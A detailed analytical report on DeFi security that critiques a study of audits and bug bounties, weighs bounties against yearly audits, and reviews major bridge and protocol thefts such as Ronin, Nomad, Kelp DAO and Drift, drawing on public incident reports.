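Landsman and colleagues report that leading auditors reduce the risk of a hack. In the raw comparison, these auditors' clients had about 45% higher odds of a hack than unaudited protocols, presumably for the same reason that audited protocols in general looked worse. Their conclusion comes from three attempts to correct for this, one of which does not support it.

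Landsman and colleagues did not find lower risk with leading auditors when they used a Heckman correction, a standard method for samples that select themselves. They estimated how likely each protocol was to buy any audit, then adjusted for that likelihood when comparing 1,849 audited protocols with each other. Clients of leading auditors had slightly more hacks than clients of other auditors, though the difference could be chance. The researchers acknowledge this when they report the result, but their introduction says they found lower risk with leading auditors across all their methods. In a simpler comparison over the first 30, 90, 180 and 365 days after launch, leading auditors' clients did slightly worse over the first 30 days and about the same over the longer periods.

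For the second attempt, Landsman and colleagues used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as an instrument. They argue that ChatGPT let programmers check more of their own code, so teams with their own programmers had less need of an expensive auditor. They counted a team as having its own programmers if it had a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After the release, such teams were about 17 percentage points less likely to hire a leading auditor. Using this drop, they estimated that leading auditors greatly reduce the chance of a hack.

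This works only if ChatGPT affected hacks at these protocols solely by changing which auditors they hired. But the researchers say hiring changed because ChatGPT helped teams find their own bugs, which should also affect hacks directly. In their test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged 84% of the known flaws in a set of contracts, compared with 62.5% for the older GPT-3.5.

Better self-review would, if anything, hide a benefit from leading auditors, because it should have reduced hacks, while the estimate implies that teams with public repositories suffered more of them after ChatGPT's release. Other direct effects of ChatGPT could make leading auditors appear to help even if they don't. Teams may have used it to write code faster and shipped more mistakes. Landsman and colleagues found that programmers on DeFi projects made noticeably fewer code changes on days when ChatGPT was down, so many evidently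 relied on it. Thieves could also have used it to study public code. Either would have raised hacks at the protocols that were hiring fewer leading auditors, and the calculation would then wrongly attribute those extra hacks to the lack of leading auditors.

The calculation also probably rests on very few hacks. It covers 1,627 protocols. If about 7% had a public repository, as in the full sample, that is about 114 protocols, and at a 4% hack rate only about five of them would have been hacked. The researchers also check whether the two groups of teams were behaving alike before the release, but the check covers May 2022 to April 2023, and nearly half of that period comes after the release. They describe the reduction in the size of losses as significant, but their estimate is −5.488 with a standard error of 5.145, which could easily be chance. A narrower version with 370 protocols does give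 a significant reduction.

The third attempt uses differences between blockchains. On some blockchains, a larger share of protocols let token holders vote on how they are run. Landsman and colleagues argue that protocols on these blockchains get more scrutiny from outsiders and so need leading auditors less. They again found that leading auditors reduced hacks and losses. But this calculation covers only 192 protocols and sorts the blockchains into four groups. At the usual rate, 192 protocols would include about eight hacks. Blockchains also differ in many ways that might matter to thieves. In their own regressions, protocols governed by token holders had more hacks, which makes it doubtful that this kind of governance affects hacks only through the choice of auditor.

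The evidence on bounties looks stronger at first. Landsman and colleagues tracked the protocols over almost 100,000 protocol-months and found fewer hacks and smaller losses in months when a protocol had a bounty. The pattern also held when they compared each protocol with itself at other times.

Timing could explain much of this. Most hacks come soon after launch and most bounties start later, so protocols mostly have bounties when their risk has already fallen. The regressions adjust for the calendar year but don't appear to adjust for the protocol's age. Many teams also start a bounty because they were just hacked. The hack then counts as a month without a bounty and the quieter months after it count as months with one, so the bounty looks protective even if it did nothing.

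To deal with such problems, the study used the ChatGPT instrument again. Teams with public repositories became more likely to start a bounty after the release, and the resulting estimate is that bounties reduce hacks. But this estimate assumes that ChatGPT affected hacks only through bounties, while the earlier one assumed it did so only through the choice of auditor. Both assumptions can't be true, and if ChatGPT changed both bounties and the choice of auditor, neither calculation isolates the effect of either. The estimated effect is also implausibly large. It implies that a bounty cuts the chance of a hack by about 28 percentage points, when only about 4% of protocols are hacked in their riskiest six months.

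The study will appear in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, and the researchers seem to have become more cautious about it. *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (Lyandres, 2024) has what is apparently a later abstract, which calls the evidence descriptive. It still reports that an audit at launch makes no significant difference to hacks or losses. It no longer reports that leading auditors or bounties reduce them, only that they help sustain trust. That caution seems about right. Leading auditors and bounties may well reduce hacks, since it would be surprising if skilled people looking for bugs never prevented one, but this study can't show how much they help.

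### What teams do after a hack

To see how teams respond to growing danger, Landsman and colleagues looked at six of the largest DeFi thefts between 2021 and 2023, which together cost about $2.2 billion. They compared protocols launched in the six months before each theft with those launched in the six months after.

Among protocols that used oracles or bridges, the share that hired a leading auditor rose by about 5 percentage points relative to other protocols, from a typical rate of 23%. The share that hired a less popular auditor fell by the same amount, so these teams were switching auditors, and the share buying audits didn't grow. The shift took about four months to appear. Lending protocols became less likely to hire less popular auditors, but not clearly more likely to hire leading ones. Auditor hiring didn't change much among protocols on several blockchains. Bounties became more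 common among all three kinds of protocol, by 0.7 to 1 percentage point a month, but less so among those that already had a leading auditor.

Teams that had suffered a hack themselves reacted more strongly. Those with a less popular auditor, or none, became several times more likely to hire a leading one. The chance that a hacked protocol had a bounty within six months rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, from about 10% before the hack. Even after that large increase, 70% or more still had no bounty. Some of these projects may have been winding down, with little left to protect, but this still looks more like teams that underestimate the cost of a hack, or don't bear it, than teams that were careful and unlucky. Protocols that had no audit before the hack were not clearly more likely to start a bounty after it.

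Auditors also lose market share after a client is hacked, but only temporarily. The loss was about 4 percentage points within three months, or about a fifth of a leading firm's average share, and it had disappeared by six months. How auditors handle the publicity may matter as much as the failure. After the 2021 theft from the bridge Poly Network, CertiK published a technical explanation within 48 hours and regained its share. Hacken, which had also audited the project, said little in public and fell from 15–20% of new protocols to below 5%. This is only one case, but it fits Knechel and colleagues' finding that both publicity and good work build an auditor's reputation.

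### Bigger bounties or more audits

People who work on DeFi security mostly agree that teams spend too little on it, but they disagree about what the extra money should buy and where it should come from. *Security Budgets and The Bounty Flywheel* (2024), from the crypto investment firm Nascent, argues for larger bounties. It estimates that 78% of DeFi protocols with more than $1 million in deposits had no bounty. Others had bounties that were tiny relative to the money at risk, such as the lending protocol JustLend, which offered at most $50,000 while holding $6 billion.

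Nascent proposes that DeFi teams fund security much as the blockchains their protocols run on do. Each year, Bitcoin and Ethereum issue new coins worth about 0.8% of their market value to pay the people who keep their ledgers secure. DeFi teams would put 1% of their token supply into a security fund every year while insiders' tokens are locked, a period Nascent optimistically assumes will last four years. They would sell these tokens and keep the proceeds in dollars or a major cryptocurrency, because a theft usually lowers the price of the project's own token just when the team most needs money.

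The fund would pay for audits, staff and monitoring, but Nascent most wants bounties that grow with deposits. It says that most teams and users would gladly pay 5% to 10% of the money at risk to someone who reports a flaw, and that teams often let thieves keep about that much in exchange for returning the rest. Nascent also expects larger bounties to encourage other security spending, because a team that might have to pay out a large sum has more reason to buy thorough audits before launch. Researchers drawn by the smaller rewards may also follow a minor bug to a serious one.

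But samczsun argues that this confuses a team's treasury with its users' deposits. A team may spend its treasury, but it has no legal authority to spend the deposits, and users won't agree in advance to give up 10% of their savings. They accept such a deal only when they would otherwise lose everything. As deposits grow, so does the possible loss, but the security budget does not. Nascent concedes much of this, noting that a successful team's cash often fails to keep up with its deposits.

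If the protocol in the earlier example, with $50 million in deposits, also had tokens worth $50 million in total, Nascent's 1% would raise $500,000 a year. That would cover the $300,000 security package in that example. But a bounty of 5% to 10% of deposits would be $2.5 million to $5 million, more than the fund would collect in all four years. The fund would hardly help a small project, since the median AI agent token would raise about $2,300 a year.

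A team pays a bounty only when someone finds a flaw, but samczsun points out that an honest team has to keep the money in reserve. He says the same money could pay for several audits over a number of years, each guaranteeing time from skilled reviewers, who would report everything they found. By contrast, the best independent researchers choose targets where they expect to find something. They may ignore an old, well-tested protocol whatever the reward, because they assume others have already checked it.

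He also sees a danger in tying the bounty to deposits. If a protocol pays 5% of deposits, reporting a critical flaw earns $500,000 when the protocol holds $10 million and $5 million when it holds $100 million. A researcher who expects the protocol to grow and doubts that anyone else will find the flaw has a reason to delay reporting it, which would leave depositors exposed in the meantime. A fixed bounty avoids this problem but becomes less attractive compared with stealing as the protocol grows.

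Very large bounties can work. In 2022 one researcher earned $10 million for reporting a critical flaw in the Wormhole bridge, the largest bounty that Landsman and colleagues list, and another earned $6 million for a flaw in the Aurora blockchain. But rewards this large are rare, and few people can compete for them. On Code4rena, a site that runs short bug-finding contests, the highest earner had made about $1.3 million in total, and the tenth-highest less than $300,000.

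samczsun proposes that protocols with large deposits have an audit every year. Companies that handle card payments or sell software to other businesses already renew their security certificates regularly. A smart contract's code may never change, but its settings and the other programs it relies on do, and people find flaws in patterns they thought were safe. He cites recent thefts from Yearn, Balancer V2, Abracadabra and 1inch as evidence that even well-tested protocols remain at risk. These thefts show that audits and bounties can both fail, but we can't tell from them whether another audit would have succeeded. Landsman and colleagues don't measure the effect of auditing code again after launch, so the case for yearly audits rests on reasoning alone. The reasoning is sound, particularly for old protocols that still hold a lot of money.

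LlamaRisk's *Bug Bounty Landscape for Assets listed on Aave* suggests that speculation is not the main reason for small bounties, because some of the worst mismatches between the bounty and the money at risk were at companies that don't depend on a volatile token. Aave, a large lending protocol, provides part of LlamaRisk's funding. In August 2025 LlamaRisk reviewed 47 assets that Aave accepts and judged the bounties for 33 of them adequate and four in need of improvement. The other ten, which made up about $19 billion of the roughly $50 billion involved, had no public bounty or one that was far too small. Their issuers included two of the most established companies in the industry, Circle, which offered at most $5,000 to protect nearly $70 billion, and Tether, which offered $10,000 to protect more than $160 billion. Both issue tokens that are meant to stay worth one dollar.

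LlamaRisk partly excuses these companies' small bounties because the companies have legal duties to their customers, can freeze stolen tokens and use fairly simple contracts. Still, their example shows that a small bounty is not in itself a sign of speculative funding. A company may offer one because it relies on its own staff and lawyers, or because it has never had to pay for a serious failure.

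Many of the bounties that LlamaRisk reviewed cover only smart contracts, not websites, private keys or staff accounts. Binance's programme for its own coin explicitly excludes web pages and email. According to samczsun, better testing and auditing of contracts have pushed attackers towards these other targets. Landsman and colleagues counted 66 DeFi attacks in 2021 and 17 in 2024, which is consistent with that shift, although the fall in crypto prices in 2022 may also have made theft less rewarding. If attackers have moved, larger bounties and more audits won't help much unless they also cover the people and machines that hold the keys.

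## Bridge thefts from Ronin to Kelp DAO

In 2022, thieves took more money from bridges than from the rest of DeFi combined. Investors and users had put large sums into crypto the year before, so the 2022 bridge thefts are the place to look for damage from speculative growth. But the largest bridge theft since then, from Kelp DAO in April 2026, came long after the boom and did not exploit a bug in any contract.

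### Lock, attest, issue

Suppose a player has 10 ether on Ethereum and wants to spend it in a game that runs on another blockchain. One blockchain can't read another's ledger, so a bridge needs someone to carry information between them.

1. The player sends the ether to the bridge's contract on Ethereum, which locks it.
2. Computers that watch Ethereum sign a message confirming the deposit. The signed message is an attestation, and the signers are validators or verifiers.
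3. A contract on the other blockchain checks the signatures and issues 10 tokens that stand for the locked ether.
4. To go back, the player destroys the tokens. The validators attest to that, and the Ethereum contract releases the ether.

Molly White, a critic of the crypto industry, compared the issued tokens to casino chips, which lose their value if the cashier runs out of cash. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) puts the rule a bridge must keep as an inequality:

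$$\text{tokens locked on the first chain} \ge \text{tokens issued on all other chains}$$

Neither contract can check this rule, because each can read only its own ledger. Both rely on attestations, so whoever can produce an attestation controls the money. A false attestation of a deposit creates unbacked tokens, which a thief can exchange for ether that other people locked. A false attestation that someone has destroyed tokens releases the locked ether directly.

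A thief can steal the validators' keys or exploit a fault in the code that checks their signatures. Honest validators can also sign messages about events that never happened, because most of them learn about a blockchain by querying servers called RPC (remote procedure call) nodes, and those servers can return false answers.

### Poly Network and Wormhole

In August 2021 a thief took about $610 million from Poly Network, which teams from the blockchains Neo and Ontology had helped set up a year earlier. Poly Network had no token of its own. One of its contracts carried out instructions from other blockchains once the validators had signed them. That contract would call almost any contract an instruction named, and it had authority over the contract that stored the list of validators' keys. The thief sent an instruction to replace that list.

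The instruction could not directly name the function that replaced keys, but Ethereum identifies functions by a four-byte code calculated from their names. The thief searched for a made-up name that produced the same code. Once the thief's key was on the list, every later withdrawal carried a valid signature. CertiK and Hacken had both audited the project. The thief returned nearly all the money within about two weeks.

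Wormhole, a bridge between Solana, Ethereum and other blockchains, lost $326 million in February 2022. The thief did not need the keys of any of its 19 validators. On Solana, a built-in program checks signatures, and Wormhole's contract read a system account for proof that the check had taken place, but it did not confirm that the account was the real one. The thief supplied a fake account, so the contract accepted a deposit that no validator had signed and issued 120,000 unbacked ether tokens.

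Wormhole's developers had already written a fix, which was in their public code repository on the day of the attack but not yet in the live contract. Wormhole had no token to sell until 2024. Its backer was Jump Crypto, a trading firm that had bought the bridge's main developer in 2021, and Jump replaced all 120,000 stolen ether within a day or so. Jump therefore had a strong reason to care about security, and the failure looks more like slow deployment of a known fix than a lack of incentive.

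### Ronin: how four keys became five

Of the bridge thefts, Ronin's is the easiest to blame on growth. Sky Mavis ran Axie Infinity, a game in which players bred digital creatures and earned tokens they could sell. The company had sold its own token, AXS, and in October 2021 raised about $150 million from venture investors led by Andreessen Horowitz. Daily players rose from tens of thousands in early 2021 to more than two million that autumn. Ethereum's fees were too high for the players' small trades, so Sky Mavis ran the game on its own blockchain, Ronin, and built a bridge between Ronin and Ethereum.

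Ronin had nine validators, and any five could approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four of them, so a thief who broke into the company would still need a signature from someone else. Ronin's *Back to Building*, the project's post-mortem, and its first public notice, Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), explain how the thief got one:

1. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked for help in giving them free transactions. The Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community that ran another validator, put Sky Mavis on an allowlist, which let the company obtain signatures from the Axie DAO's validator.
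2. The arrangement ended in December. Nobody took Sky Mavis off the list.
3. Attackers sent employees tailored phishing messages on social media and compromised one of them. From there they got into the company's systems and gained control of its four validators.
4. On 23 March 2022 they used the server that had handled the free transactions to get the Axie DAO's signature. With five signatures, they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar token, in two transactions worth about $624 million.
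5. On 29 March a user complained about being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether, and Sky Mavis discovered the theft.

The rule still required five signatures, but after November a single break-in could obtain all five. In IT Pro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency*, Ronghui Gu, CertiK's chief executive, blamed the leftover permission and connected it with an effort to expand the game.

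Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, which made the bridge more likely to stop. Suppose each validator is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. A bridge that needs five of nine validators would stop about 0.003% of the time, while one that needs eight would stop about 7% of the time. Stopping that often is a serious problem for a game with two million daily players. The developers admitted that they had "made some trade-offs", according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*.

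The trade-off can explain the threshold but not the forgotten permission, which would have cost almost nothing to withdraw. Even if the permission raised the chance of a total loss by only one in a thousand, it added about $624,000 to the expected loss. A team that bore only a tenth of that would still lose $62,400 on average, far more than the cost of deleting one entry from a list. The lapse therefore doesn't fit Gordon and Loeb's account of weak incentives, in which a team weighs the cost and decides not to pay. Probably nobody at Sky Mavis was keeping track of the permission. Incentives may still matter indirectly, since a fast-growing company has to choose between hiring someone to review old permissions and adding players.

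Ronin had no system to flag large withdrawals, so the theft went unnoticed for six days. It promised afterwards to require human approval for withdrawals of that size.

Sky Mavis raised another $150 million in April 2022, led by the exchange Binance, to help repay users. The company also pledged its own assets, and the core team pledged personal funds. Investors evidently thought the business was worth more than the loss, so the owners had plenty to lose from a theft. Most of the visible security work came later, including a bug bounty of up to $1 million and outside audits by Verichains and CertiK. Ronin described itself as "the gold standard when it comes to security" in its post-mortem, before those audits were finished. The bridge reopened on 28 June.

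### Harmony, Nomad and BNB Bridge

A few days earlier, thieves had taken about $100 million from the bridge of another blockchain, Harmony. The bridge needed only two of five keys to approve a withdrawal, and the thieves got two. The FBI blamed Lazarus, the North Korean group it also blamed for the Ronin theft. Harmony's users had no rich investor to repay them, and in 2026 one person was still asking on Aave's governance forum for compensation for the victims.

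Nomad failed because of its code. The bridge had opened earlier in 2022 and had no token. Venture funds led by Polychain Capital had invested $22 million in it that spring. Nomad published a digital fingerprint for each batch of messages, instead of having many validators sign each message, and allowed about half an hour for objections. After that, anyone could prove that a message belonged to the batch and have it carried out.

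On 21 June the team upgraded the contract and set zero as an accepted fingerprint. Zero is a common starting value and would have been harmless by itself. But the contract also recorded zero as the fingerprint of any message that nobody had proved, so it treated every unproved message as valid.

On 1 August a thief noticed the fault. Others didn't need to understand it, since they could copy the first thief's transaction and replace the address with their own. Hundreds did, and within hours they had taken about $190 million. Friendly hackers returned some of it, but users bore most of the loss. Quantstamp had audited Nomad's contracts weeks before the upgrade.

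The faulty version was about six weeks old when thieves found the fault, so this case fits the new-code explanation better than any other here. The upgrade may also have been hasty, but a careful team could have made the same mistake because neither half of the fault was dangerous alone. The DAO's bug was similar in that respect.

In October 2022 another fault in checking code let a thief forge a message to the BNB Bridge, which serves a blockchain closely linked to Binance, and create tokens worth about $570 million. The blockchain's operators stopped the whole network within hours, which kept the thief from getting away with more than about $100 million. Critics of such blockchains consider it a weakness that a few dozen operators can agree to stop the network.

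### Kelp DAO

Kelp DAO accepts deposits of ether and gives depositors a token called rsETH in return. It earns fees by using the ether to help secure Ethereum and other services. It raised $9 million in a private token sale in 2024, and by April 2026 it held more than $1.6 billion, according to QuillAudits' *KelpDAO rsETH $292M Bridge Exploit (Explained)* (2026). It used a bridge to let people hold rsETH on other blockchains.

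The bridge used a messaging system from a company called LayerZero, which lets each project choose its own verifiers. If a project requires two, both must attest to a message before the contract accepts it. Kelp DAO required one, which LayerZero Labs ran.

The attack began six weeks before the theft. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes it in detail:

- On 6 March, attackers tricked a LayerZero developer into copying a malicious code repository, which installed software that gave them access to the developer's computer. The company's security software did not detect it.
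- From 30 March they used the developer's login sessions to explore LayerZero's cloud systems.
- By 18 April they had altered two of the RPC nodes that LayerZero's verifier used. The nodes returned false answers to the verifier and correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so the monitoring showed nothing wrong.
- That afternoon they flooded the outside RPC nodes with traffic until those nodes stopped responding. The verifier was built to switch to whichever nodes still worked, which left only the two that the attackers controlled.

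At 17:35 UTC the verifier wrongly attested that someone had destroyed 116,500 rsETH on a blockchain called Unichain. The Ethereum contract then released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, of the 116,723 it held. The attackers did this without obtaining the verifier's keys.

The false message was easy to spot from its number. Ethereum accepted message 308 when Unichain's ledger showed that it had sent only 307. A second verifier with accurate data would not have signed the message, but it would have needed different RPC nodes, since two verifiers that depend on the same servers can fail together.

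Soon afterwards LayerZero's verifier signed another false message, for 40,000 rsETH. By then the contract held about that much again, probably because the thief had sent some of the stolen rsETH back through the bridge to use it on another blockchain. Kelp DAO reacted faster than Ronin, which had taken six days to notice its loss. It had already frozen the receiving address, so the transfer failed. This saved about $100 million, based on the price of rsETH at the time of the first theft.

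Auditors had reviewed some of Kelp DAO's code before the theft, but in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) found no audit whose scope covered the attack. The security firm Runtime Verification wrote in *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) that the contract had worked as its designers intended.

#### Whose fault was the single verifier?

The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp DAO for using one verifier against LayerZero's advice. The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* reported Kelp DAO's reply that one verifier was LayerZero's default and that LayerZero had confirmed it was appropriate. In a longer rebuttal, described in yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, Kelp DAO accused LayerZero of blaming its users for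 a failure of its own infrastructure.

LayerZero later conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone on high-value transfers. It said it had not monitored what the verifier was protecting, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response*. But LayerZero added in its May report that Kelp DAO had once required two verifiers and had reduced them to one. The report gives no reason for the change. Kelp DAO maintained that LayerZero had approved the setup, according to the crypto news site The Defiant.

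These accounts are mostly compatible. Kelp DAO weakened its own protection, and LayerZero, its supplier, accepted the result and took payment for each message. The strongest evidence against LayerZero is that 47% of the applications on its system had the same minimal setup, according to Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard*. LayerZero had probably made its recommendation too easy to ignore.

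LayerZero's two accounts of its own security are also hard to reconcile. In April it said that its staff had only the access they needed. In May it announced that developers' credentials would no longer carry the equivalent of administrator access to the RPC systems, so some must have carried it before. LayerZero no longer lets its verifier serve as a project's only verifier, and it promised a default of at least three. It also advised projects to put their settings under a multisig, whereas a single ordinary account had controlled Kelp DAO's settings.

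#### Who paid

Selling so much rsETH at once would have crashed its price, so the thief used 89,567 of the tokens as collateral on the lending protocol Aave and borrowed about $193 million, almost all of it in ether. Aave's contracts worked correctly, but they accepted rsETH at its usual price because they had not yet received the information that much of it had no backing.

The cost to Aave's lenders depended on how Kelp DAO shared out the loss. Suppose someone had borrowed $95 against $100 of rsETH. If every holder took an equal cut of about 15%, the collateral would fall to $85 and the lenders would be $10 short. If only holders on other blockchains took the loss, their collateral would fall to $26 and the lenders would be $69 short. Aave estimated the total shortfall at $123.7 million in the first case and $230.1 million in the second. Meanwhile, borrowers had taken all the ether in Aave's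 pools on five blockchains, so depositors who may never have heard of Kelp DAO couldn't withdraw theirs.

Outsiders covered much of the shortfall. A council with emergency powers over the blockchain Arbitrum froze 30,766 ether held by the thief, worth about $71 million at the time. Other projects, including Lido, EtherFi and Mantle, contributed to a joint rescue, and TokenLogic (2026), in *[ARFC] rsETH Incident Funding Update*, proposed that Aave's token holders contribute too. The contributions passed $320 million, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*.

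LayerZero lost customers, including the custodian BitGo and the exchange Kraken. A Korean news report by 채 (2026), *레이어제로 해킹 후폭풍, BitGo·크라켄·와이오밍까지 150억달러 대이탈*, said that $15 billion in assets had moved to LayerZero's competitor Chainlink by August. Landsman and colleagues found that auditors win back their market share within six months of a client's hack, but it is too early to tell whether LayerZero will do the same.

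### Did bridges become safer?

Immunefi, which sells security services, calculates that bridge losses fell from $1.9 billion in 2022, or 73% of all DeFi losses, to about $20 million in 2025, or 3%. Losses from the rest of DeFi fell only from roughly $710 million to $660 million, so nearly all of the decline in the total came from bridges.

Immunefi attributes this to teams retiring or strengthening the designs that failed, which it describes as mostly small groups of validators with low thresholds. That fits Ronin and Harmony, but they accounted for only $724 million of the 2022 losses. Wormhole, Nomad, the BNB Bridge and the smaller Qubit bridge lost about $1.17 billion in total, and all four had faults in their code.

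*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) offers two other possibilities: fewer new kinds of bridge and more auditing of the existing ones. Beyer found that bridge problems made up a shrinking share of what auditors reported after 2023 and thought this was consistent with both, but the data can't separate them. Fewer new kinds of bridge would reduce thefts even if nobody had learned anything.

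Luck probably played a part too. Three thefts made up $1.52 billion of the 2022 losses, and without them the bridges' share of that year's total would have been about 35%. With so few large thefts, one quiet year is weak evidence. Gattermayer and colleagues still counted 17 thefts from bridges in the first half of 2026, with an average loss of less than $4 million.

That average leaves out Kelp DAO's $292 million loss. Gattermayer and colleagues sort incidents by the type of project affected, and they put Kelp DAO under "other protocol" because it is not primarily a bridge. Beyer sorts by cause and counts only four bridge exploits in more than four years. Beyer puts Wormhole and Nomad under faulty signatures, and Ronin must also be under another heading, since it alone lost more than the four bridge exploits combined. The table shows how much these choices matter.

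| Dataset | Bridges' share of losses as published | A different way to count | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunefi, 2022 | 73% | Count only the $100 million that the BNB Bridge thief kept | about 66% |
| Beyer, January 2022 to March 2026, including exchanges | 7.6% | Add Ronin, Wormhole and Nomad | about 22% |
| Gattermayer and colleagues, first half of 2026 | 6.7% | Add Kelp DAO | about 38% |

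Each of these classifications is reasonable for some purpose, but judging whether bridges are dangerous requires counting every theft that used one. By that measure, the risk fell sharply after 2022 and then returned in a single afternoon.

Kelp DAO's case suggests that the decline came partly from projects learning from old faults and partly from the risk moving elsewhere. Many projects stopped building their own bridges and rented a shared messaging service instead. Their contracts improved, but hundreds of projects could now depend on one supplier's servers. The intruders needed to breach only the weakest setup that held enough money.

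### Growth or design?

The thefts were so large in large part because bridges grew quickly during the boom. Ronin held hundreds of millions of dollars within about a year of opening, and Nomad held $190 million within months.

Growth explains much less about how the thieves got in. It directly contributed only to the Ronin theft, where the pressure of new users led to the permission that the attackers used. Without that permission, the attackers would have had four keys and needed a fifth, which they might still have found. Poly Network, Wormhole, Nomad and the BNB Bridge had coding errors that could have occurred at any rate of growth. Kelp DAO had been on LayerZero's system since January 2024, and a decision to change settings exposed it.

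How the projects raised their money explains even less. Poly Network, Wormhole and Nomad had no tokens of their own when they were robbed, so their teams could not have cashed out early by selling them. Sky Mavis and Kelp DAO did have token money behind them. A handful of famous cases can't show that token funding has no effect on the odds of a theft, but thefts can clearly happen without it.

The attackers' skill matters more. North Korean groups carried out the Ronin, Harmony and Kelp DAO thefts. They began both the Ronin and Kelp DAO thefts by targeting one employee, and for Kelp DAO they worked inside a supplier for weeks. This timing and method fit the skilled-attackers explanation.

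Design has the most effect on the size of each loss. Ronin's attackers emptied the bridge in two transactions, and Kelp DAO's took 99.8% of the locked tokens in one. If both bridges had limited total withdrawals to 5% of their holdings per day, Kelp DAO would have lost about $15 million before its team intervened. Ronin, where nobody noticed the theft for six days, would still have lost about $165 million. A limit gives a team time to respond, but the team can use that time only if someone notices the theft.

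Limits and higher thresholds also annoy customers. Both Ronin's low threshold and LayerZero's automatic switch to whichever servers still worked kept a bridge running when some of its parts failed. A bridge that often stops will lose users to one that doesn't, whether or not there is a boom. Commercial pressure therefore probably did weaken these bridges, but a company with no token would also feel pressure to keep its service available. The losses from a mistake fell largely on other people. At Kelp DAO, they threatened lenders on Aave who had chosen neither the verifier nor the bridge.

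## Drift and other audited projects that were robbed

On 1 April 2026, seventeen days before the Kelp DAO theft, thieves took about $285 million from Drift Protocol in twelve minutes without using a bug in its code. Drift is a DeFi protocol on the Solana blockchain where people lend, borrow and trade with borrowed money. It had paid for at least two substantial audits. Trail of Bits' *Drift Protocol* (2022) lists 20 issues from a six-week review, none of them rated above medium, though the auditors left four unrated. Neodyme's *Security Audit* (2024) reports one critical flaw and some lesser ones from a review of about ten weeks, but still calls Drift's security "excellent".

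### How the thieves took over Drift

Drift's administrator could add new kinds of collateral, choose where their prices came from and change the limits on withdrawals. A multisig called the Security Council held these powers, and any two of its five members could use them. The security firm behind BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) worked mainly from the ledger, while Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol*, from a group that sells cover against DeFi losses, has more about the people involved. Together they give this sequence:

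1. In autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm approached Drift's contributors at a conference. They met them again in several countries and put more than $1 million of their own money into the protocol. They also shared links to software they claimed to be building. Malware in a code repository and in a fake app gave them access to at least two contributors' devices.
2. In March 2026 the attackers created 750 million units of a token called CVT. They put about $500 behind it on an exchange and traded it with themselves until it had a price history near $1.
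3. They got two council members to sign transactions that would hand over the administrator's powers. A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds. A feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid until someone uses or cancels it, so the attackers could collect signatures and wait.
4. On 27 March Drift changed the council's membership, which voided the signatures. By 30 March the attackers had new ones. According to Nexus Mutual, the change also removed the timelock, a compulsory delay before the council's decisions took effect.
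5. On 1 April Drift made a routine test withdrawal. About a minute later the attackers submitted the signed transactions and became the administrator. They made CVT acceptable as collateral, switched to a price source they controlled and raised the withdrawal limits to about $500 trillion. Then they deposited CVT and withdrew real assets in 31 transactions.

Even at $1 each, 750 million CVT would have counted as $750 million of collateral. Drift held only about $550 million, according to Digital Money Box's *$285M Bug Or Human Error?* (2026).

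The two accounts differ on how the attackers got the signatures. BlockSec, writing two days after the theft, thought the attackers had misled the signers without compromising their keys. Nexus Mutual, writing about a week later, called the theft a key compromise that began with the infected devices. Either way, the signatures were valid and the contracts accepted them.

Investigators attribute the theft to a North Korean group. Drift's token lost nearly 40% of its value within a day, so anyone on the team who still held it lost money too, though users lost more. At least 20 other protocols had money in Drift, and together they lost more than $22 million. *Drift Protocol Partners with Tether to Recover from Major Exploit* (Miller, 2026) reports that Tether promised up to $127.5 million towards the recovery. But in October victims were getting back only about one cent on the dollar, according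 to *The Drift Hacker Just Moved $61 Million* (Stone, 2026).

### Could a better audit have helped?

A more careful search for bugs would not have stopped the theft. Neodyme's auditors reviewed the source code, design and economics of Drift's own program. They excluded third-party software, which would include the multisig system the council used. The number of signatures and the length of the delay were settings that Drift could change at any time, and it changed them almost two years after the audit.

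The auditors did look at the administrator's powers. They titled one finding "Admin Can Pass Invalid Oracle Accounts" and rated it informational, their lowest grade, which is reasonable if the administrator is honest. If they had assumed that a thief had become the administrator, they might have recommended that the code impose a cap on daily withdrawals, or a delay on new collateral, that the administrator could not override. That might have made the loss much smaller.

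Nexus Mutual lists six precautions and says that any one of them would have changed the outcome. That claim seems too strong for requiring a third signature, because the attackers had replaced their voided signatures within three days. A delay of 24 to 48 hours is more convincing, because the takeover would have been visible on the public ledger before it took effect, although somebody would still have had to be watching.

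A delay would have cost almost no money, just as revoking Ronin's forgotten permission would have, so underspending doesn't explain very well why the team didn't have one. The team may have given it up because it slows urgent repairs.

### Bybit

Bybit's staff also gave genuine approvals to something they hadn't meant to approve. Attackers altered the approval page, which belonged to a service called Safe, and the staff signed a disguised upgrade to the contract that held the money. Auditors had reviewed that contract but not the page. The exchange lost $1.4 billion in February 2025, in the largest crypto theft so far, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025), this theft was about 40% of everything that crypto thieves took that year.

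Bybit is an exchange, not a token-funded protocol. Attackers used much the same method on both, so the method doesn't depend on how the victim raised its money.

### What auditors find and what thieves use

Beyer compared 23,818 findings from the public reports of 22 audit firms with 218 thefts documented by the news site Rekt, which totaled $7.76 billion. The data run from January 2022 to 27 March 2026, just before the Drift theft.

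| Type of problem | Share of audit findings | Share of stolen money |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a contract's logic | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Faulty access control | 9.8% | 12.8% |
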